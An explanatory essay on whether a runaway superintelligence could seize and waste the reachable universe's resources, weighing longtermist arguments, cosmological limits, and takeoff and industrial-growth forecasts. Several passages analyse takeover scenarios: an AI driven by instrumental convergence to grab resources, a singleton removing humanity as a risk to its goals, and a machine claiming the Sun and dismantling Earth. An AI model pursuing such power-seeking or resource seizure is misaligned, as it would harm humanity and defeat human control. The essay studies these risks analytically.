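# Resource consumption by a runaway superintelligence and the long-run value of the future

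## The question and the argument behind it

A runaway superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking and that people can no longer control. Most discussion of such a system concerns the people alive when it appears. A less familiar worry is that the system might take most of the matter and energy that anything from Earth could ever reach, then use them up early or on things of no worth. The billions of years ahead might then hold very little of value. One of the main reasons philosophers give for caring about human survival is the size of the future it makes possible, and in that case this reason would be weaker than it looks.

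### From a clever machine to a shortage of matter

The first step in the scenario comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The abstract of his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

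The term now covers any rapid rise in AI ability that comes from AI systems improving AI systems. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes Good's passage at the start of a study of the growth rates involved, and notes that many people have since questioned it. People still dispute whether the growth would reinforce itself.

Using up a galaxy takes mines, factories and spacecraft as well as intelligence, so the scenario also needs an industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *the next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, lays out the usual chain. AI research speeds up first, and then so do other fields that are short of researchers, enough for perhaps 300 years of technological growth in a decade. Robotics improves, and robots begin to build more robots. The 300-year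 figure is an informal guess and deserves little weight. The self-replication of robots matters more, because growth of that kind continues until something physical stops it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists the allocation of newly valuable resources beyond Earth among the questions humanity would have to answer much faster than its institutions normally work.

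The physical limit is the supply of matter and free energy, which is energy that can still do work (sometimes called negentropy). Starlight can run a machine, a forest or a brain, but afterwards the same quantity of energy leaves as waste heat, which nothing can use again. Free energy therefore runs out even though the total amount of energy stays the same. Matter serves as both building material and fuel. A cleverer civilisation can get more computation or more living out of each unit of these resources, but it cannot make more units. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, only the available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe constrain a superintelligence in the long run. The last two determine the size of the reachable universe, the region that something leaving Earth now could ever get to.

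Exponential growth runs into such limits sooner than one might expect. In *The future of growth*, Magnus Vinding considers a civilisation that already harvests the stars of the Milky Way and whose energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year. If it could turn all the galaxy's other ordinary matter into stars without expending any resources, it would gain only about 50 more years of growth. Growth would then end, but the civilisation could keep using energy at its peak rate for as long as the stars shone. Later ages would be barren only if the supply of energy ran out, and reaching the highest possible rate of use would not by itself exhaust it.

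### The longtermist premise at stake

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders usually argue for it from three premises. *Longtermism*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, states that we should care how the lives of future individuals go, that the number of those individuals could be vast, and that we have an opportunity to affect how the long-run future goes. Forethought's *Longtermism* (2025) gives the same three premises.

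The resource scenario challenges the second premise but not the first. A person living a million years from now could matter as much as anyone alive today even if nobody turns out to be living then. Much depends on the second premise. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *How to neglect the long term* that the likely existence of vast numbers of future people is enough on its own to raise the moral stakes of our decisions enormously, even for someone who sees no value in making more people exist. By his estimate, our descendants may well outnumber us by more than 100,000 to 1.

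Other estimates go far higher. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) defend a stronger view, that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They borrow a set of rough scenarios for the number of future lives. A civilisation that stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species would have 10¹⁴. One that fills the solar system with biological people would have 10²⁷, and one that spreads across the Milky Way would have 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if minds can run on computers. In a sum weighted by probability, the largest scenario that anyone takes at all seriously far outweighs the rest. Even a credence of 0.01 percent in biological people filling the Milky Way contributes 10³² expected lives. Nearly the whole total therefore depends on matter and sunlight beyond the Earth, which a runaway superintelligence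 might take.

The same arithmetic keeps the expected total large, however. Greaves and MacAskill point out that even a 50 percent credence in no future beings only halves the expected number. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, so someone who otherwise accepted it but was 99 percent sure that a superintelligence would waste everything should cut it to 10²². The resource argument has to be close to certain to make the future small in expectation, or its defender has to reject multiplying small probabilities by enormous values, as some critics of longtermism already do for other reasons.

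### The argument in six steps

Writers on AI and the far future have supplied most of the parts, but the argument has no canonical statement. A reconstruction goes like this:

1. An intelligence explosion would give some agent or agents the power to take most of the resources in the reachable universe.
2. Those agents would take them.
3. They would then either (a) dissipate the resources early or (b) spend them on worthless things.
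4. Nothing of value can exist without such resources.
5. So the long-term future has little value.
6. So preserving humanity for the sake of that future matters less than longtermists claim.

Step 1 is about power and step 2 is about motive, since an agent could have the power and not use it. The usual reason to expect an agent to use its power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. For example, the resources of another star would help both an agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to build temples. Greaves and MacAskill use this reasoning to explain why a system that had taken over the Earth would go on to settle space. The reasoning applies to more than misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend and would reject. In one of their scenarios,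 an authoritarian leader hands control to a superintelligence that faithfully pursues his ideology for as long as civilisation lasts.

Both steps concern "most" of the resources, and the remainder could be large. On the figures above, a biological civilisation confined to the solar system would have ten trillion times as many lives as the Earthbound one, but a billionth of what the Milky Way could support. If a superintelligence left people the Sun and its planets and took everything else, the future would have "little value" compared with what was possible, but clearly not compared with all of human history so far. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an outcome of this sort, in which a superintelligence that chose to keep humanity could let people live as well as physics allows with whatever resources it gave them.

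Step 3 is clearer if "using" a resource is split into three stages. An agent claims a resource by gaining control of it, converts it by rebuilding it into something else, and dissipates it by permanently turning it into waste heat. Only dissipation is physically irreversible. A superintelligence could claim a million galaxies while nearly all their free energy remained.

Step 4 is the least controversial. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with suns heating empty rooms and unused energy disappearing into black holes. Bostrom writes that an advanced civilisation could have used the negentropy lost this way to create worthwhile lives. He argues that this point should persuade both utilitarians, who hold that total well-being is what matters, and people who also value friendship, noble character or beauty, as long as they count each person's good in full however many others there are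 and do not discount it for coming later.

The move to step 5 depends heavily on those conditions, which amount roughly to additive value, the view that the value of a future is the sum of the value of the lives or goods in it, whenever they occur. A person who thinks one splendid civilisation is nearly as good as a billion can accept step 4 and still reject step 5, since a tiny share of the resources would be enough for one civilisation.

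The move from step 5 to step 6 is weaker than it looks, because it considers only one reason for preserving humanity, and there are others that concern people alive today. David Kristoffersson (2020), in *The 'far future' is not just the far future*, observes that many people who work on existential risk expect a great technological transformation within about 50 years, which would make its dangers a direct concern for most people now living. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Living people have a reason to avoid annihilation, and facts about distant galaxies don't weaken it.

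The second half of the definition is a bigger problem for the argument. A superintelligence that wasted the reachable universe would curtail the potential of life from Earth about as drastically as anything could. The outcome in step 3 is therefore itself an existential catastrophe, and a longtermist who thinks that people can still prevent it has a reason to try harder. Step 6 follows only if no one can prevent the waste. In that case, longtermism's third premise, that we can affect how the future goes, fails along with the second.

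### Running out and spending badly

The two branches of step 3 support different arguments. In the exhaustion argument, the later future has little value because the resources will have run out early. In the misuse argument, the whole future has little value because the agents in control will use the resources for worthless things. People who worry about a runaway superintelligence "using everything up" can easily have both arguments in mind without noticing the difference.

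How fast resources are used and what they are used for are separate questions. Suppose the reachable universe holds only 1,000 units of free energy, each enough for one good life, and that value is additive. The owner of these units can use them all within the first thousand years or spread them evenly over a million years. The owner can also use them for good lives or for paperclips, Bostrom's stock example of a goal that is worthless to everyone except the machine that has it.

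| How the owner spends the 1,000 units | Good lives in the whole future | Good lives after year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| On good lives, quickly | 1,000 | 0 |
| On good lives, slowly | 1,000 | 999 |
| On paperclips, quickly | 0 | 0 |
| On paperclips, slowly | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the resources run out early and leave 999,000 of the million years empty, but the future as a whole is still as good as it could have been. The resources last the full million years in the bottom row, but none of that time has any value.

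The exhaustion argument is about the right-hand column, and step 5 is about the middle one. Connecting them requires a further premise, perhaps that a good life is worth less if it comes early, or that a long history has value apart from the lives in it. The premise could also be physical, since the example assumes that a unit of free energy supports one life no matter when the owner spends it, and that might be false. Christian Tarsney, in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, gives two reasons why the far future could hold so much more value than the near future: its duration and spatial extent. Early exhaustion reduces the duration but need not reduce the extent. With a fixed stock of free energy, a civilisation that lasts a tenth as long can be ten times as large while it lasts.

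Greaves and MacAskill start the far future at around 100 years from now. If a superintelligence used up a galaxy's resources over the next hundred thousand years, almost all of that use would take place in the far future, and any good that came of it would count toward the total that longtermists care about. Step 5 is therefore true only if the period of use is also worth little. This is easy to miss because the phrase "long-term future" might suggest only the time after the resources are gone.

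The misuse argument covers that case, where speed makes no difference. The value of the future then depends on what the agents in control want and on whether the minds they create along the way have lives that matter.

### Who has argued for it

*How singleton contradicts longtermism*, a short LessWrong post by the user kapedalex, comes closest to stating the argument in full. According to kapedalex, critics of longtermism mostly attack its third premise, but the first two are more doubtful. The first agent to reach superintelligence, kapedalex argues, will probably become a singleton, a single agent that controls everything. Instrumental convergence will then lead it to treat any independent agent, including humanity, as a risk to its goals, and the easiest way to deal with that risk is to remove such agents and prevent new ones from arising. Even a well-meaning superintelligence might do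 terrible things if the alternatives involved more suffering. Any agents it did create would not need consciousness, so kapedalex concludes that they would not have it and that the world would probably end up morally "empty".

This argument concerns the misuse of resources, not their running out. It also proves less than kapedalex supposes. The first premise of longtermism, which the post gives as the moral equality of generations, is about how to count future people if there are any, so an empty future does not contradict it. The absence of consciousness does not follow from its being unnecessary, since it could arise as a by-product of something else. Greaves and MacAskill reach nearly the opposite conclusion from similar assumptions. They expect a superintelligence to have a use for a large workforce in pursuing its goals. They allow that this workforce might be almost all AIs, but see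 reasons to think that such beings would have moral status. On their view, a takeover would change how well future beings live, for better or worse, but need not reduce their number. A commenter on the post replies that someone who is sure a singleton is coming can remain a longtermist and put all their effort into making it a good one.

*Losing the Future*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more carefully for a similar conclusion. The human way of thinking is only one way to solve a problem, and rarely the most efficient. So the main reason to expect any particular feature of life or minds to exist in the distant future is that something prefers it to every alternative. Humans would presumably pick a future with consciousness and happiness, but a system with other goals would have no special reason to. The claim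 is about what to expect in general, so it allows for exceptions, and it does not depend on a single agent or on the removal of rivals.

Less has been written about the exhaustion argument. The closest account is an online essay, *thinking (ever better) will continue*, which finds it plausible that a burst of growth in the use of negentropy will give way to a long era of slower growth, and maybe eventually to decline. The essay describes this as a pattern in energy use and computation, and cautions that the universe has several times turned out to be larger than people thought. It would take further argument to show that the later ages are worthless, and more still to show that the whole future is.

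### Two meanings of "astronomical waste"

Writers now use "astronomical waste", a phrase from Bostrom's paper, in two senses. Bostrom means the value lost because the settlement of space is delayed. Until then, stars burn through free energy that could have supported worthwhile lives, more than ten trillion of them for each second of delay by his most cautious estimate. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic entry, *Astronomical waste*, notes that authors who use the phrase in support of longtermism typically mean the value lost if expansion fails altogether or goes wrong. Carl Shulman, for example, applied it to human extinction by a sudden asteroid impact. The entry offers "astronomical stakes" as a name for this looser sense.

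The two senses of "astronomical waste" conflict in the case of a runaway superintelligence. A system that expanded to the stars as soon as it could and used all of them to make paperclips would leave very little of their energy unused, so it would waste little in the strict sense. In the looser sense, it would be about the largest astronomical waste possible, because that energy would produce almost nothing of value.

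## How much can be reached, and what it means to use it up

A real superintelligence would have a finite stock of resources, like the owner of the thousand units in the earlier example. The stock is enormous, but most of it is so far away that any machine built on Earth would need billions of years to reach it.

### The edge of the reachable universe

Space is expanding, so distant galaxies are moving away from ours, and the expansion is speeding up. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. In the standard model of cosmology (ΛCDM), the density of dark energy never changes. In the long run, the model predicts that the distances between far-apart galaxies double every 12 billion years.

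This doubling limits how far anything can travel. The limit is easiest to see in co-moving distance, which measures how far apart places are today and ignores any later expansion. Suppose distances were already doubling every 12 billion years. During the first doubling, light leaving the Earth would cover about 8.7 billion light years of co-moving distance. During the second, all distances would be twice what they were in the first, so the light would cover only half as much co-moving distance, and during the third only a quarter. The series 8.7 + 4.3 + 2.2 + … adds up to about 17.3 billion light years, which is the limit however long the light travels.

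The true limit is slightly lower, because space is currently expanding faster, in proportion to its size, than it will later. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates a radius of 16.5 billion light years for the reachable universe, which he calls the "affectable universe". Anders Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a study of how quickly a civilisation could settle space, uses a horizon of about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15.4 billion light years. A review article, *Issues on the cosmological constant*, gives 5.1 billion parsecs, which is close to Ord's value. Sandberg's sphere has about a fifth less volume than Ord's, but the difference is too small to affect anything that follows.

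Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Each year the horizon closes in by about one light year and about three more galaxies pass permanently out of reach, a loss of around one part in 5 billion. Waiting a million years before setting out would put 0.02 percent of the galaxies out of reach, waiting 100 million years about 2 percent, and waiting 10 billion years about 80 percent.

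Gravity can hold matter together even as the universe expands. Ord compares a galaxy to two weights on a rubber sheet, joined by a spring that represents gravity. If the spring is strong enough, the weights stay together however far the sheet stretches. In *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, Nagamine and Loeb ran a simulation from the observed positions of nearby galaxies to 84 billion years in the future. They found that matter around a cluster stays bound to it if the average density inside that matter's orbit is now more than about 18.6 times the average density of matter in the universe. This threshold is higher than it would be without dark energy, because a larger sphere encloses more dark energy, and the stronger outward push can carry off matter that would otherwise have fallen back.

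Nagamine and Loeb expect the Milky Way and its large neighbour Andromeda to merge, although their simulation was too coarse to follow individual galaxies that closely. The simulation showed that the Local Group, the small collection of galaxies that includes both, will not fall into the Virgo cluster, the nearest big one. Virgo will cross the horizon in about 88 billion years. *The Future of the Local Large Scale Structure* (2007) likewise concludes that objects that have already collapsed and settled will remain bound despite the expansion. Ord estimates that after about 150 billion years nothing leaving the Local Group could ever reach another group, and only 55 of the 20 billion galaxies would still be accessible from here.

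The expansion of the universe therefore limits how long distant resources can be reached, but not how long they can be used after a machine arrives. A machine that settled in a cluster 5 billion light years away would lose contact with the Earth but could still use the cluster's resources.

### What slower travel leaves out

The horizon marks how far light can go, and nothing with mass can quite match it. Sandberg reports a calculation for probes that leave at half the speed of light. A probe that accelerates once and then coasts can reach 1.24 billion parsecs. One that keeps re-accelerating to its original speed can reach 2.36 billion. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the shares of the light-speed volume are:

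- single launch: (1.24 / 4.71)³ ≈ 0.018, or about 2 percent
- continual re-acceleration: (2.36 / 4.71)³ ≈ 0.126, or about 13 percent

Coasting reaches much less far because the expansion of space gradually slows a craft relative to the galaxies it passes. Stopping to re-accelerate once every billion years extends the reach to 2.31 billion parsecs, which recovers nearly all of the loss. Sandberg's result for constant speed agrees with Ord's rule of thumb that a craft holding a constant fraction of light speed reaches that same fraction of the distance. Half the distance gives an eighth of the volume. Of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, about 370 million would be reachable by coasting and 2.5 billion by holding a constant speed.

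This bears on step 1 of the argument. An agent expanding at half the speed of light could not take most of the resources in the reachable universe, however intelligent it was. Taking even half the volume would require averaging about 79 percent of light speed for billions of years. At 10 percent of light speed, the agent could reach a thousandth of the volume, which still contains some 20 million galaxies.

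A machine could also reach matter that it can't use. Ord notes that dark matter and the thin plasma between the galaxies make up 98 percent of all matter. Nobody knows how to use dark matter, and the plasma may be too sparse to collect.

### If dark energy is changing

All of these distances assume ΛCDM, which looks less secure than it did when Ord and Sandberg wrote. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) has measured the distances of millions of galaxies. Combined with observations of supernovae and of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, these measurements suggest that dark energy varies over time. *ΛCDM* (2025) puts the strength of this evidence at three to four sigma, which means chance alone would produce such a discrepancy between once in 400 tries and once in 16,000.

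Cosmologists have not settled what the signal means. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the open problem as separating new physics from systematic errors in the measurements. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that no single dataset accounts for the signal, although its strength depends on which data are included. The uneven distribution of matter around us could also mimic the signal. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) simulated a universe whose dark energy is constant on average and placed 20 imaginary observers in it. Because of this unevenness, one of them inferred values consistent with DESI's. This explanation is therefore possible, but it would require some bad luck.

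The size of the reachable universe depends heavily on *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which equals −1 in ΛCDM. Ord explains that if *w* is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and a finite horizon remains. If *w* is above −1/3, the acceleration stops and there is no limit to the number of galaxies one could eventually reach. If *w* is below −1, the expansion would tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms within a finite time.

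Some newer models fall well outside the middle range. In an extreme fit to the DESI data discussed in *ΛCDM*, the expansion of the universe has already stopped accelerating. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) examines one model of decaying dark energy and finds a 93.8 percent preference for a future transition that may end in the collapse of the universe. That percentage applies only within that model, so it is not a forecast that the universe will collapse.

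The figure of 20 billion galaxies could thus be far too low, or there might be much less time to use them than ΛCDM implies. What follows relies mostly on travel times to nearby galaxies, which these uncertainties hardly affect.

### Claiming, converting and dissipating the Sun

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Its mass is about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, which by *E* = *mc*² is equivalent to 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules. At the Sun's present rate of output, that energy would last 4.5 × 10²⁰ seconds, or about 14 trillion years, which is roughly a thousand times the current age of the universe.

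The real Sun will stop shining long before then. By Ord's figures, stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into starlight over their whole lives. At its present rate, the Sun would use up that share in at most 14 billion years. When it goes out, nearly all the rest of its mass-energy will remain in its burnt-out core and the gas it has thrown off.

A superintelligence could claim the Sun without changing any of these numbers, because claiming it would not yet use anything up. It would need enough machines in orbit to control who gets the light, and the Sun is only eight light-minutes from Earth. For humans, the claim alone could be decisive, since people cut off from sunlight would die whether or not the Sun's energy had been used.

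Conversion would take longer. The usual proposal for capturing a star's whole output is a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors, and the material for it would come from the planets. The energy needed to pull a uniform ball of mass *M* and radius *R* apart against its own gravity is 3*GM*²/5*R*, where *G* is the gravitational constant. For the Earth this is about 2 × 10³² joules, which the Sun emits in roughly a week. Pulling all the planets apart would take nearly two centuries of the Sun's output, most of it for Jupiter, and pulling the Sun itself apart would take about 18 million years of it. These are minimum times if sunlight is the only source of power, because real planets and stars are denser in the middle and real machines waste energy.

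If Earth were dismantled, its atoms would still exist, and someone with enough energy could make another planet out of them. Earth's living things would be gone for good, which is a serious loss but a different kind from using up free energy.

Capturing the Sun's light would not use up the Sun any faster, because the Sun dissipates its energy whether or not anyone uses it. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2 billion of that energy, and almost all the rest escapes into space unused. A Dyson sphere would catch the light, use it, and release the same amount of energy as waste heat. A superintelligence could do this to every star in the galaxy without making any of them burn out sooner.

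### Saving energy by switching off stars

In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković tries to quantify the light that now escapes unused. He assumes that the Local Supercluster, the large region of galaxies around us, has the output of a trillion Suns. He estimates that it loses enough free energy each century to process 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits of information at the present temperature of deep space. He also assumes that a civilisation could use a tenth of this and that a human being amounts to 10²³ bits, which gives a loss of 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes for each century of delay.

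The first figure is sound, but the second is doubtful. By the same rule for turning energy into bits, a human body running on 100 watts uses the energy equivalent of 10²³ bits in about three seconds. The number of lifetimes is therefore far too high unless future minds use vastly less energy than ours. Expressed as mass, the loss is very slow. A trillion Suns shining for a century give off energy equivalent to the mass of about seven Suns, and Ćirković puts the ordinary matter in the supercluster at about 10¹⁵ solar masses, so the loss is about seven parts in 10¹⁵ per century.

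An owner who had no immediate need for the energy could avoid wasting starlight by taking stars apart, which would stop nuclear fusion and save the hydrogen for later. How much this would save depends on the most efficient way available to turn matter into energy. If nothing is more efficient than fusion, starlight is nearly all the energy an owner could get, and stars use some of it up every year they shine. Other processes might be much more efficient. Ord points out that matter falling into a black hole through the hot disc around it gives off 5.7 percent of its mass as light. At that efficiency, the Sun's mass would supply its present output for about 800 billion years. All the light that stars ever emit would then be less than 2 percent of the energy an owner could have extracted from them, so the loss from letting them shine would be minor.

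A patient superintelligence could leave more free energy for later ages than an uninhabited universe would. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes a civilisation that spreads out, takes control of a great deal of matter and then lies dormant, because each unit of energy will support more computation once the universe is colder. The paper offers this as an explanation of why astronomers see no aliens, and predicts that such a civilisation would damp down natural processes that waste energy. It could therefore claim a galaxy hundreds of billions of years before using it up. The gap could also be very short, since an owner might destroy resources to keep them from a rival. Sandberg's study of settlement races assumes that an owner could do this by turning matter into waste heat.

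### How early is "early"?

An intelligence explosion might take only years. It would happen in one place, though, and its effects could spread no faster than light.

| Destination | Earliest arrival at light speed | Earliest arrival at half light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Nearest star beyond the Sun | 4 years | 8 years |
| Far edge of the Milky Way | 75,000 years | 150,000 years |
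| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |
| Virgo cluster | 52 million years | 104 million years |
| Half of the galaxies reachable at that speed | 30 billion years | 30 billion years |

The bottom row is from Ord. The two times are equal because the galaxies a slower craft can reach are fewer and closer. He adds that reaching 90 percent of them would take 60 billion years, and reaching 99 percent would take about 100 billion years, seven times the present age of the universe. Many stars would still be shining then, and new ones would still be forming.

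The physicist Frank Tipler, in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), uses the same kind of limit to estimate how soon intelligent life could use up the matter around it. He expects intelligent life to spread through space like "a horde of locusts, devouring all matter in its domain", because he thinks its survival depends on turning matter into energy. But he writes that our descendants could not use up the galaxy in less than 100,000 years, the time light takes to cross it, or the Virgo cluster in less than 60 million years.

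Both numbers are slightly too high to be minimums. The Earth is not at the edge of the galaxy, so light from here reaches the far side in about 75,000 years. Nagamine and Loeb cite several methods that put Virgo at 16 million parsecs (52 million light years), give or take 2 million parsecs. The reasoning is still sound, and it depends only on the speed of light.

In his wider cosmology, Tipler maintains that the known laws of physics require the universe to be closed and eventually collapse, and require life to survive until then, with its knowledge growing without limit as the end approaches. He describes this as a return of teleology, the explanation of events by the goals they serve. ΛCDM has no such requirements, and in it the universe expands forever. The 60-million-year figure can be used in the exhaustion argument, but Tipler reaches the opposite conclusion about a lone civilisation.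 He thinks life would run out of resources too soon if many intelligent species competed for them, but that if such species are rare, the speed of light will limit consumption to a rate that can be sustained until the end of time.

The table gives arrival times, and a machine could not use any resources before then. Ord calculates that nothing sent from the Earth can travel more than 8.2 billion light years and still return, even at the speed of light. That is half the radius of the reachable universe, so about seven-eighths of its volume lies beyond that distance. Only machines already there could use those resources, and they could never send anything back to Earth.

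### What could be gone within centuries

The speed of light is no obstacle inside the solar system. A superintelligence with enough machinery could claim everything there within years. Once it had built collectors to capture the Sun's entire output, it could, on the figures above, take apart the Earth in a week and the other planets in a couple of centuries. Anyone else who needed those resources would effectively have lost them.

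Dissipating the whole solar system that quickly would be much harder, because nearly all of its mass is in the Sun. Releasing 14 trillion years' worth of energy in 300 years means releasing it at 48 billion times the Sun's present rate, which is about half the light output of the Milky Way. The machine doing this would also have to get rid of the heat. A shell as wide as the Earth's orbit that absorbed all of today's sunlight would settle at about 120 °C. To stay that cool with 48 billion times the power passing through it, the shell would need a radius of about three and a half light years, most of the way to the nearest star. A machine that could run hotter would need less room, and an agent that only wanted to destroy the energy might not care about temperature at all. But an agent trying to use the Sun's mass-energy for something would have good reason to take much longer than a few centuries.

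The exhaustion argument therefore works on two very different timescales. Everything people now depend on could plausibly be taken and rebuilt within a few human lifetimes of the first superintelligence's arrival. For the whole reachable universe, "early" can only mean something like the first hundred billion years, which is early compared with the trillions of years for which the smallest stars will burn. Even the nearest part of that universe would mostly stay out of reach for a while. Sandberg uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year for the Sun's neighbourhood, which puts about 450,000 of them within 300 light years. Three centuries of expansion at the speed of light would leave at least 10²¹ other stars untouched.

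## Would a superintelligence be able to take the resources, and would it want to?

The distances to other galaxies set a minimum time for reaching them, but no existing machine could come close to that minimum. Today's AI systems would first have to speed up research, that research would have to lead to an industry that runs without people, and that industry would have to spread beyond Earth. Even then, a machine able to take a galaxy's resources would need a reason to do so.

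### Can AI research speed itself up?

In Forethought's 2025 paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate the growth rates behind this route. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while the research effort AI systems could supply was growing about 25-fold a year. AI companies' computing power for running models grew 2.5-fold a year, and more efficient models did about ten times as much work with each unit of it. AI contributed so little to research at the start that even this growth hardly affected the total. They think it likely that AI systems will match the combined effort of human researchers within two decades, after which total research effort would grow at something like the AI rate.

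Their model includes two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. With both included, a century of progress at the recent pace would fit into a decade if research effort rose about 600-fold over that decade, roughly doubling each year. To account for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. In their cautious scenario, where the largest training runs stop growing once AI reaches parity with humans, research effort still rises ten-million-fold.

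That leaves a large margin, but it treats the shortage of experiments as a fixed multiplier. If a drug trial takes five years, thinking faster won't finish it in one. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some fields, but in others they expect AIs doing research to get around it by using simulations, reanalysing old data and planning each experiment very carefully.

None of this requires AI systems to improve AI systems, but progress could be even faster if they do. A feedback loop in software can sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of this at roughly even. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes this loop from similar ones in chip design and chip production. It predicts that all of them will eventually level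 off, perhaps long before they reach any physical limit.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that such forecasts assume more growth than anyone has shown to be likely. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. For that to happen, rapid growth would have to continue until machines were about as far above us as we are above mice, but many quantities grow fast for a while and then level off. A 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad also discusses a model of Bostrom's in which machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

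Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI to level off too. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 US-approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also limit a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest gets no faster, the whole runs only ten times faster. Chip factories take time to build, and the best transistors are already only about ten atoms across. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

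These points are not equally strong. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Forethought's model already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Bottlenecks are harder to answer, because steps that extra thinking cannot speed up still limit overall progress.

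Recent evidence shows that AI is doing much more of the work of AI research. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reported that the length of machine-learning tasks leading models could generally complete was doubling roughly every seven months. Extending that trend, they estimated that within three to six years models could automate many cognitive tasks that take human experts up to a month.

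Researchers write less code by hand, but that does not show how much faster their research goes. Thorstad calculates that if coding had taken four-fifths of their time and AI made it instantaneous, the research would go at most five times as fast. Binder expects enormous changes, but he writes that current systems are not close to doing everything human workers can, and that he has tried and failed to automate his own job. A self-sustaining loop depends on how much better the software gets with each doubling of effort, which none of this evidence measures.

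The resource argument, though, doesn't depend heavily on the speed of the takeoff. At the rate Ord gives, a delay of a thousand years would put only about one in five million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. If Thorstad is right, a *runaway* superintelligence would be less likely, because people would have more time to notice what their machines were doing and correct it. But his objection gives much less reason to doubt that a machine will ever be able to settle the galaxy.

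### From factories to the Sun

An industrial explosion might not require superintelligence. Binder assumes only artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He argues that AGI could also operate robots, since people have done skilled physical work through remote-controlled machines for decades. He then asks how fast an economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers.

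Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow by reinvesting its output. Binder finds that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, because extra factories are of little use without people to staff them. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

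Growth would start more slowly, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. Mining raw materials is only about 1 percent of output, so even a steep rise in its cost would not slow growth much. Oil would run short, but an economy that gave up fossil fuels could still double in about two years. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people.

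Binder estimates what would be possible if machines could do all the work. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses give very little indication of how likely an industrial explosion is. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review, considers nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth is still unwarranted.

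On Earth, heat would eventually become a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on the planet would warm it by tens of degrees. Humanity now uses energy at about 0.01 percent of the rate at which sunlight arrives, so reaching that point would take 5,000-fold growth, or a little over 12 doublings. Solar panels add much less heat, because the ground or sea would have absorbed most of the same light anyway, but the available sunlight limits their growth to about 13 doublings. At Binder's rates, growth on the Earth's surface would reach these limits within a few decades.

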